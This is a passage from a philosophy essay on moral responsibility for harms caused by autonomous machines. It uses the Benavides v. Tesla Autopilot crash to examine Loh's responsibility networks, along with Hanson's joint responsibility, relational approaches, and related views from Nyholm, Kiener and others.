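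The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts of a fatal crash, most of which the two sides accepted. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida, using the driver assistance system Autopilot. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

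McGee later testified that he knew it was his job to watch the road but had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts" from Autopilot for inattentive driving. He often cleared them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. According to the owner's manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it on roads like this one.

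In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. With Loh's five elements, the case looks like this:

| Element | McGee's responsibility | Tesla's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The driver | The company |
| Object | Looking away, speeding and running the stop sign | Autopilot's design and the warnings about it |
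| Authority | The jury, though only in dividing the fault | The jury and the courts |
| Addressee | Benavides Leon and Angulo | Benavides Leon and Angulo |
| Normative criteria | Traffic law and the duty to drive carefully | Florida's product liability law |

The table is useful because it shows that the driver and the company answer for different things. Tesla tried to blame McGee, but his carelessness does not show that Autopilot was well designed. The case also shows a weakness in Loh's division between users and makers. The user decided to switch Autopilot on, and the maker decided where it would work. But Tesla restricted it to highways only in the manual, not in the program, so users could ignore the restriction.

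McGee alone would be responsible under Matthias's account of the manual, since he used the system in a way the manual warned against. The jury evidently thought that a manual does not pass all responsibility to the driver if the company knows drivers ignore it and could easily stop them.

In February 2026, Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported that the trial judge had refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August. The Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had said that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored the driver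 with a camera and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber replies that such features were not standard at the time, and that the braking feature could have made cars stop for nonexistent hazards.

Whoever wins, the result will be about legal liability, which can differ considerably from moral responsibility. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so his 67% share of the fault mainly reduced the compensation Tesla owed. Tesla's share of the compensation was a little over $42 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so the company with a third of the fault owes far more than the total compensation of roughly $130 million. Marquette Law School also points out that if McGee had been the one injured and had sued Tesla, the same percentages would have left him with nothing in most states, even though Tesla's conduct would have been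 no better.

### Does a network close the gap?

*Benavides v. Tesla* is a hard case about sharing responsibility, but it isn't a responsibility gap of Matthias's kind, because there was plenty of human fault. Such a gap would require an attentive driver, a careful manufacturer that advertised honestly, and a system that, after the sale, learned something dangerous that nobody could have foreseen. The network would still contain the same parties, but it is not clear that any of them would be to blame.

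If a robot lacks the capacities for responsibility, Loh by default assigns responsibility to its designers and users, at least as long as humans are the only genuine moral agents. This does not follow. Only humans can be responsible for things, but some harms, such as those caused by an earthquake, are nobody's responsibility. To close the gap, Loh would have to show that some human is responsible for the particular harm, not just that no robot is.

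Loh's road traffic example is also mainly about the future. Designing roads and teaching young drivers are tasks, whereas the gap is about who is to blame after something has gone wrong. But people are often to blame when they have neglected a task, so a network can make the gap smaller by revealing neglected tasks that nobody had thought of, such as Tesla's failure to act on 23 strikeouts. If everyone did their task properly and the harm happened anyway, the network includes only people who did nothing wrong.

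Loh also gives no rule for dividing responsibility among those who did do something wrong. Unlike the percentages of fault a jury assigns, Loh's degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 100, so two fully capable drivers could each be fully responsible for the same collision. Loh's rule therefore at most limits how responsible each party can be, and doesn't determine each party's share.

Loh comes closest to a rule for dividing responsibility in a footnote to the German article, which suggests that civil law may already contain the beginnings of a responsibility network. Section 254 of the German Civil Code reduces damages according to fault, and someone who has paid can try to recover the money from others. After an accident with an autonomous car, the victim could claim from the vehicle's keeper, who could claim from the manufacturer, who could claim from the software company. But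 section 254 is about the victim's own contribution to the harm, so it does not divide fault among several wrongdoers. German law also makes a vehicle's keeper liable even without fault, which is a sensible way to compensate victims but does not settle who is morally responsible.

A theory of responsibility networks ought to address what makes one party more responsible than another, since that is a theoretical question as well as a practical one. It would be unfair to expect exact percentages from Loh, who does not set out to give practical advice.

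Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, has a better answer. He thinks that automated cars and military robots can be fairly sophisticated agents, but that they act in collaboration with humans, who start, supervise and manage what they do. This leaves much less room for responsibility gaps than many ethicists think. Nyholm attributes more agency to machines than Loh does, but still holds humans responsible. His view is useful because we can apply it by looking for who was supervising the machine and who could have stopped it. In Key Largo that was mainly McGee, but Tesla also had a supervisory role, since its system was counting his lapses.

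Supervision does not always settle who is responsible, though. A supervisor who could not have foreseen or prevented what the machine did is in much the same position as the operator of Matthias's Mars vehicle. Nyholm can reply that someone chose to send out a machine that nobody could properly supervise. This reply is plausible for a company that sells such machines, but it makes the company responsible for taking a risk, which may be less serious than being responsible for a death.

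More recent authors have also challenged the idea of a responsibility gap. In a 2025 Cambridge handbook on the law and ethics of AI, Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann deny that a gap must arise when autonomous technology causes harm, which leaves open that one sometimes does. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. On his view, many people are responsible for the same harm, and the practical difficulty is dealing with so many of them.

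Kiener's picture fits Loh's network quite well, since Loh's degrees of responsibility can add up to more than one whole. It also explains why a long list of parties can feel like a gap. If thirty people are each partly responsible for an injury, each can point to the other twenty-nine, and the victim may never get an answer from anyone. But Kiener's picture, too, requires that these people really are responsible, and listing everyone involved does not establish that they are.

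The philosopher David Gunkel distinguishes three responses to the responsibility gap. Instrumentalism 2.0 holds that machines, however clever, are tools for which humans are responsible. Machine ethics attributes some moral agency to machines, and hybrid responsibility spreads responsibility across humans and machines. Machine ethics corresponds closely to Loh's field of robots as moral agents, and hybrid responsibility to the inclusive approaches, such as F. Allan Hanson's idea of joint responsibility.

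Instrumentalism fits the field of robots as moral patients less well, because Gunkel sorts views by who is responsible for the harm, while Loh sorts them by what kind of thing a robot is. Loh's second field can include both a philosopher who thinks robots are mere tools and one who wants to give them rights, as long as they agree that only humans are responsible. In the 2019 article, the responsibility network is an instrumentalist response, although it sounds like a hybrid one, because every subject in it is human. The 2017 chapter, where driver and car share responsibility as a unit, is much closer to Gunkel's hybrid response.

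## Responsibility that arises between humans and machines

In Loh's responsibility network, only humans are responsible, each because of their own capacities. Inclusive approaches, the third field of robot ethics, reject both ideas. In *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, Loh first criticizes the exclusive approaches, which classify robots as moral agents or patients by their individual properties. Loh then asks what responsibility would be if it did not depend on such properties.

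### Centres, essences and objects

Loh objects that exclusive approaches put one kind of being at the centre of morality: humans in anthropocentrism, beings that can suffer in pathocentrism, living things in biocentrism, and all of nature in physiocentrism. Each view can be a moral claim about who has intrinsic value (value for its own sake) or an epistemic claim about who can recognise value. Loh argues that even philosophers who include more beings in morality usually start from the human being as the normal case. Loh does this too when discussing robots as agents, comparing Kismet and Cog with humans in communication, autonomy and judgement.

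Exclusive approaches also tend to be essentialist, defining a kind of being by properties it must have. Loh's earliest example is the Greek thinker Alcmaeon, who held that other creatures perceive but only humans understand. Racists and sexists argue in a similar way when they deny certain people the properties that supposedly matter. Often, nobody can verify who has these properties. We can't prove that another person has free will or know what it is like to be that person, yet we assume such things about humans and not about machines.

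These are good reasons to distrust some lists of properties, but not all. Free will may be impossible to verify, but courts regularly establish what a defendant knew, and engineers can test whether a robot learns. Sexists who said that women could not reason were wrong, and their opponents could prove it by pointing to women's ability to reason. The argument from discrimination therefore counts mainly against false or irrelevant claims about properties.

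Third, Loh criticises the division between knowing subjects and known objects, which Loh traces to epistemic centring. If only humans can recognise value, they are the subjects, and everything else is an object to which they grant or deny value. Loh considers this paternalistic, since an animal or a robot would matter only because humans had decided that it did.

Inclusive thinkers want people to notice the harm done by particular forms of essentialism and particular distinctions between subjects and objects. They do not want to abolish all essentialism or every such distinction, or to degrade humans. But Loh adds that they seek to put all other beings on the same "level" as humans, with fundamental moral rights, which is a much more radical aim. Loh counts even smartphones as moral patients, and it is hard to see how a smartphone and a child could be moral equals if any useful distinction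 between them remains.

### Relational in the narrow sense

Responsibility is relational in a broad sense because a full statement of it must specify five things. Loh regards this as a point about grammar, since theft is relational in the same way, requiring a thief and something stolen. In the narrow sense, responsibility exists only in the interaction between beings and is not a property of any one of them. A conversation is somewhat similar, since nobody can have one alone.

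Loh gives two reasons for thinking that responsibility arises between humans and machines. First, people always depend on other humans and on things, so the self-sufficient agent is an illusion, though perhaps one that society needs. Second, observers create the objects they know rather than simply finding them. Responsibility arises in this process, and the whole arrangement of human and nonhuman "subject-objects" bears it.

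These ideas draw on three theorists of science and technology. Loh takes from Donna Haraway the view that we must consider the situation when we judge what somebody has done. Haraway is best known for writing about the cyborg, a mixture of human and machine. Suchman explains in *Agencies in Technology Design* that the cyborg had become an icon of military projects, and that Haraway reclaimed it to show how closely people and machines could work together for good ends.

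Karen Barad, a physicist and philosopher, uses the term "intra-action" for an encounter through which things first become separate, whereas "interaction" suggests that they were separate before they met. Barad builds on the physicist Niels Bohr, who gave the example of someone feeling their way through a dark room with a stick. A person who holds the stick firmly feels the wall, as if the stick were part of their body, but one who holds it loosely feels the stick itself. For Barad, each apparatus of observation makes a temporary "cut" of this kind between subject and object. Loh borrows the word "apparatus" for the arrangement that bears responsibility.

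Suchman uses such ideas to argue that the capacity to act belongs to arrangements of people and things. One of her examples is a study of anaesthesia. As the patient goes under, the work of keeping them alive passes gradually from their body to a group of staff and machines, and later passes back. No single member of the group does all of it at any point.

The problem with Loh's version of these ideas is that if observers create the objects they know, observers are back at the centre. By contrast, Suchman reports that for Barad the relation comes before both observer and object, and that material things "kick back" when people handle them. Suchman also warns against ignoring the differences within an arrangement. She follows Haraway in drawing attention to the human labour that makes machines work, because when that labour is overlooked, "humans disappear and artifacts are mystified". The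 same danger exists with responsibility, since attributing an accident to the whole arrangement could help a careless manufacturer avoid blame.

### Hanson's joint responsibility

Loh's main example of an inclusive theory of responsibility comes from the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson. In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, Hanson (2009) argues that the subject of an action is not always a human individual. When a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, Hanson thinks the subject consists of the student, the database, the hardware and the software. If an action requires several participants, human or not, they all perform it together. Hanson calls such a combination an extended agency. Since moral responsibility for an act lies with the subject that performed it, the extended agency has joint responsibility.

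Hanson illustrates this with a murder by two people. One provokes the victim to chase him into the street, where the other runs the victim down with a car. (In Loh's retelling, the conspirator chases the victim.) Hanson agrees that the car is not responsible by itself, because only the two humans are free to choose and aware of the consequences. But he regards freedom and awareness as "necessary but not sufficient" for responsibility. The victim must also be run down, which could not have happened without the car. Hanson concludes that the humans and the car are responsible together.

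This conclusion does not follow. Hanson (2008), in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, had already argued that moral responsibility is a kind of causal responsibility. Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, replied that an object does not become morally responsible just because it was causally necessary. In the murder case, the victim was as necessary as the car, and even ran into the street, so by the same reasoning the victim would share responsibility. Hanson could say that the victim was not part of the plot, but the car was not part of it in any sense that would make it guilty either.

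Hanson's other arguments are not much better. He imagines a girl who learns to ride a bicycle, later drives a car, and finally becomes President of the United States, with the power to order a nuclear attack. Her responsibility grows enormously, although she is equally careful throughout. Hanson thinks individualists cannot explain this, but that he can, because he treats woman-with-bicycle and woman-with-bomb as different subjects. Loh's five elements provide a simpler explanation, in which the subject stays the same and the object of her responsibility changes.

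Loh objects that Hanson slips back into individualism by insisting that an extended agency must include a human, because the human is "the locus of the will". The quotation comes from a passage about intentions, but Hanson says much the same about responsibility, so the objection doesn't depend on it.

Still, a group may need a human member without that member alone being responsible. A company, for example, cannot exist without people, but it can owe money that none of them owes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a similar view, that groups can be blameworthy separately from their members, though individualists dispute this. If groups can be responsible at all, Hanson can consistently require a responsible group to have a human member.

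Loh is right, however, that Hanson's view is still essentialist in Loh's sense, because he treats will and awareness as properties that humans have and cars lack. Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, also notes the special role Hanson gives to the human will, and contrasts him with the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. Verbeek holds that moral agency arises only in the relations between humans and things, so neither "has" it on its own.

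The comparison with a company also does little to show that the car shares responsibility. A company's members contribute to its decisions, which may differ from what any of them would have decided alone, but the car contributed nothing to the decision to kill. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes collective agents, in which several agents act together, from extended agents, in which a person is coupled with a device that is not autonomous. In the murder, the conspirators form a collective agent, while the car is at most an extension of its driver.

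Hakli and Mäkelä deny that humans and robots can form responsible hybrid agents, but they take wearable AI seriously. A paper they co-wrote describes an imaginary woman, Mari, whose severe borderline personality disorder leaves her unable to choose freely. A shirt with built-in AI helps her control her impulses, so she can make moral decisions that she could not make without it. A person's responsibility can therefore depend on a device, but this does not show that the device deserves any blame.

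Hanson does not close the responsibility gap either. He gives the example of Eurotransplant, whose computers rank patients waiting for organs. If such a system learned, he argues, it would eventually become impossible to separate what the humans did from what the computers did, and we could only hold them responsible as a whole. But Hanson accepts that people are not responsible for completely unforeseeable consequences. If a learning system sent a kidney to the wrong patient and nobody could have foreseen it, his own necessary condition for responsibility would not be met, so there would be no joint responsibility.

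### Tensions in Loh's position

Loh writes that responsibility "cannot be attributed to a single agent", but adds a few lines later that we can call individuals responsible for their actions. The two claims are compatible if responsibility is like being an aunt, which requires relatives but is true of a single person. However, responsibility would then be relational only in the way that theft is, and the narrow sense would add nothing. If the whole arrangement bears the responsibility instead, it is unclear how we could hold one murderer responsible.

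Cash (2010) offers an alternative in *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy*. He regards individual responsibility as a special case that derives from something communal, and individuals as one of many places where responsibility can lie. Loh could accept this, but would have to give up the claim that responsibility never belongs to a single agent. Loh may instead mean only that we should consider the circumstances. That is sensible but hardly new, since courts already consider threats and ignorance, and Loh's traditional list of capacities includes awareness of context.

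The idea that responsibility arises between humans and machines is also in tension with Loh's discussion of networks, where Loh doubts that responsibility can bring order to confusing situations without a defined subject. An arrangement of humans and machines is a defined subject only if we know what belongs to it. After a crash, for example, it is unclear whether the arrangement includes the driver's phone, the road or the people who trained the software. Barad's cuts suggest that there is more than one way to draw this boundary, and Loh does not say who should draw it. Even if someone did, only the humans in the arrangement could explain themselves, and for Loh being responsible means being answerable.

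In the conclusion, Loh suggests adding "mathenocentrism", named from a Greek word for learning, to the list of centrist views. Machines that can learn would have intrinsic value, while simpler robots would have only high instrumental value. This looks very much like what Loh has criticised, since it selects one property and puts the beings that have it at the centre. Unlike free will, learning can at least be tested for. But a spam filter learns from the messages its user marks as junk, and nobody thinks that deleting the filter would wrong it, so Loh would need to explain why learning matters morally.

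Perhaps Loh is only describing where an exclusive approach might lead. The suggestion builds on functional equivalence, an idea from the field of robots as moral agents, and Loh ends the article by inviting readers to look beyond centrist views. But Loh does not present the suggestion as something to overcome.

Loh reports that inclusive thinkers criticize exclusive theories for leaving discriminatory assumptions in place and sometimes even defending them as objective. Exclusive thinkers reply that inclusive theories blur both concepts such as responsibility and the boundaries between species, and have not settled who decides which beings to include. Loh does not answer this serious charge. Hanson admits that "responsibility" has a different meaning in his theory, so a critic could agree that the car is part of what is responsible in his sense and still ask who is responsible in the ordinary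 sense.

### Answering to nonhumans

A year later, Coeckelbergh and Loh called the relationality of the five elements "thin" and looked for a "strong" kind that starts from the other, not from the responsible subject. They found it in Emmanuel Levinas, for whom responsibility begins when the "face" of another person makes a demand on me. I have to respond before I can ask whether either of us has the right properties. They took from Bruno Latour the idea that things also have a place in moral and political life, although humans must speak for them. The addressee of responsibility, which many theorists leave out, thus becomes the most important element and can be nonhuman.

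Coeckelbergh and Loh are not sure that machines can be responsible in any sense, which is more cautious than the 2019 article. They answer the question of who is responsible with "I am", which restores a definite subject but also changes the question. If a galloping robot dog knocks over a child, a passer-by who hears the child crying has a responsibility to help but is not to blame for the accident. The child's parents will still want to know who is to blame.

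Coeckelbergh and Loh say they are exploring this view, not defending it. They admit that a theory built on personal encounters does not easily extend to global problems. They also expect disagreement about whether a rock or an AI system can demand anything, but think this debate should come after the encounter. The debate probably has to happen at some point, and people will then presumably argue about properties again, such as whether the system can suffer or want something.

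In 2023, Loh and Loh still present the inclusive approaches as a third strand of robot ethics, with a chapter by David Gunkel as their example. Gunkel argues that questions about the moral status of robots are really about whom we include when we say "we". Puzio thinks Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are not relational enough, because they still treat humans and robots as separate individuals who then enter into relationships. Puzio argues that in robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon and robot adapt to each other and a new "hybrid action" emerges. But Puzio concedes that it is unclear how a being that exists only through its relations could be accountable for anything. Puzio also denies that ethics can rest on relationships alone, since human dignity is supposed to protect people regardless of how others see them.

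Even authors who reject properties as a basis for ethics find them hard to avoid. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) bases moral consideration on relational engagement rather than on verified facts about what an AI system is. Yet it would make this consideration proportional to "relational capabilities", such as the capacity to reflect and respond adaptively, which would need rigorous criteria. Someone would have to check whether a system meets those criteria, as in any exclusive approach.

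In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) apply relational ideas to a medical case. Researchers invite Noah, a boy who compulsively washes his hands, to join a study of a wristband. The device measures skin conductance and heart rate variability and alerts the wearer when stress rises. Noah's therapists do not fully understand how it processes the data and have to rely on his parents and technicians, and Noah cannot always control himself. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises within such a network and that we cannot attribute it to separate actors, human or digital.

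They also write that the distinction between human and technical agency does not simply disappear, and that accountability for past actions belongs to an agent who can answer for them. They face the same tension as Loh but come closer to resolving it, because they separate accountability from forward-looking responsibility. Noah, his family, his therapists and the engineers can share the task of using the wristband well, but a particular person may still have to answer for any harm it does him.
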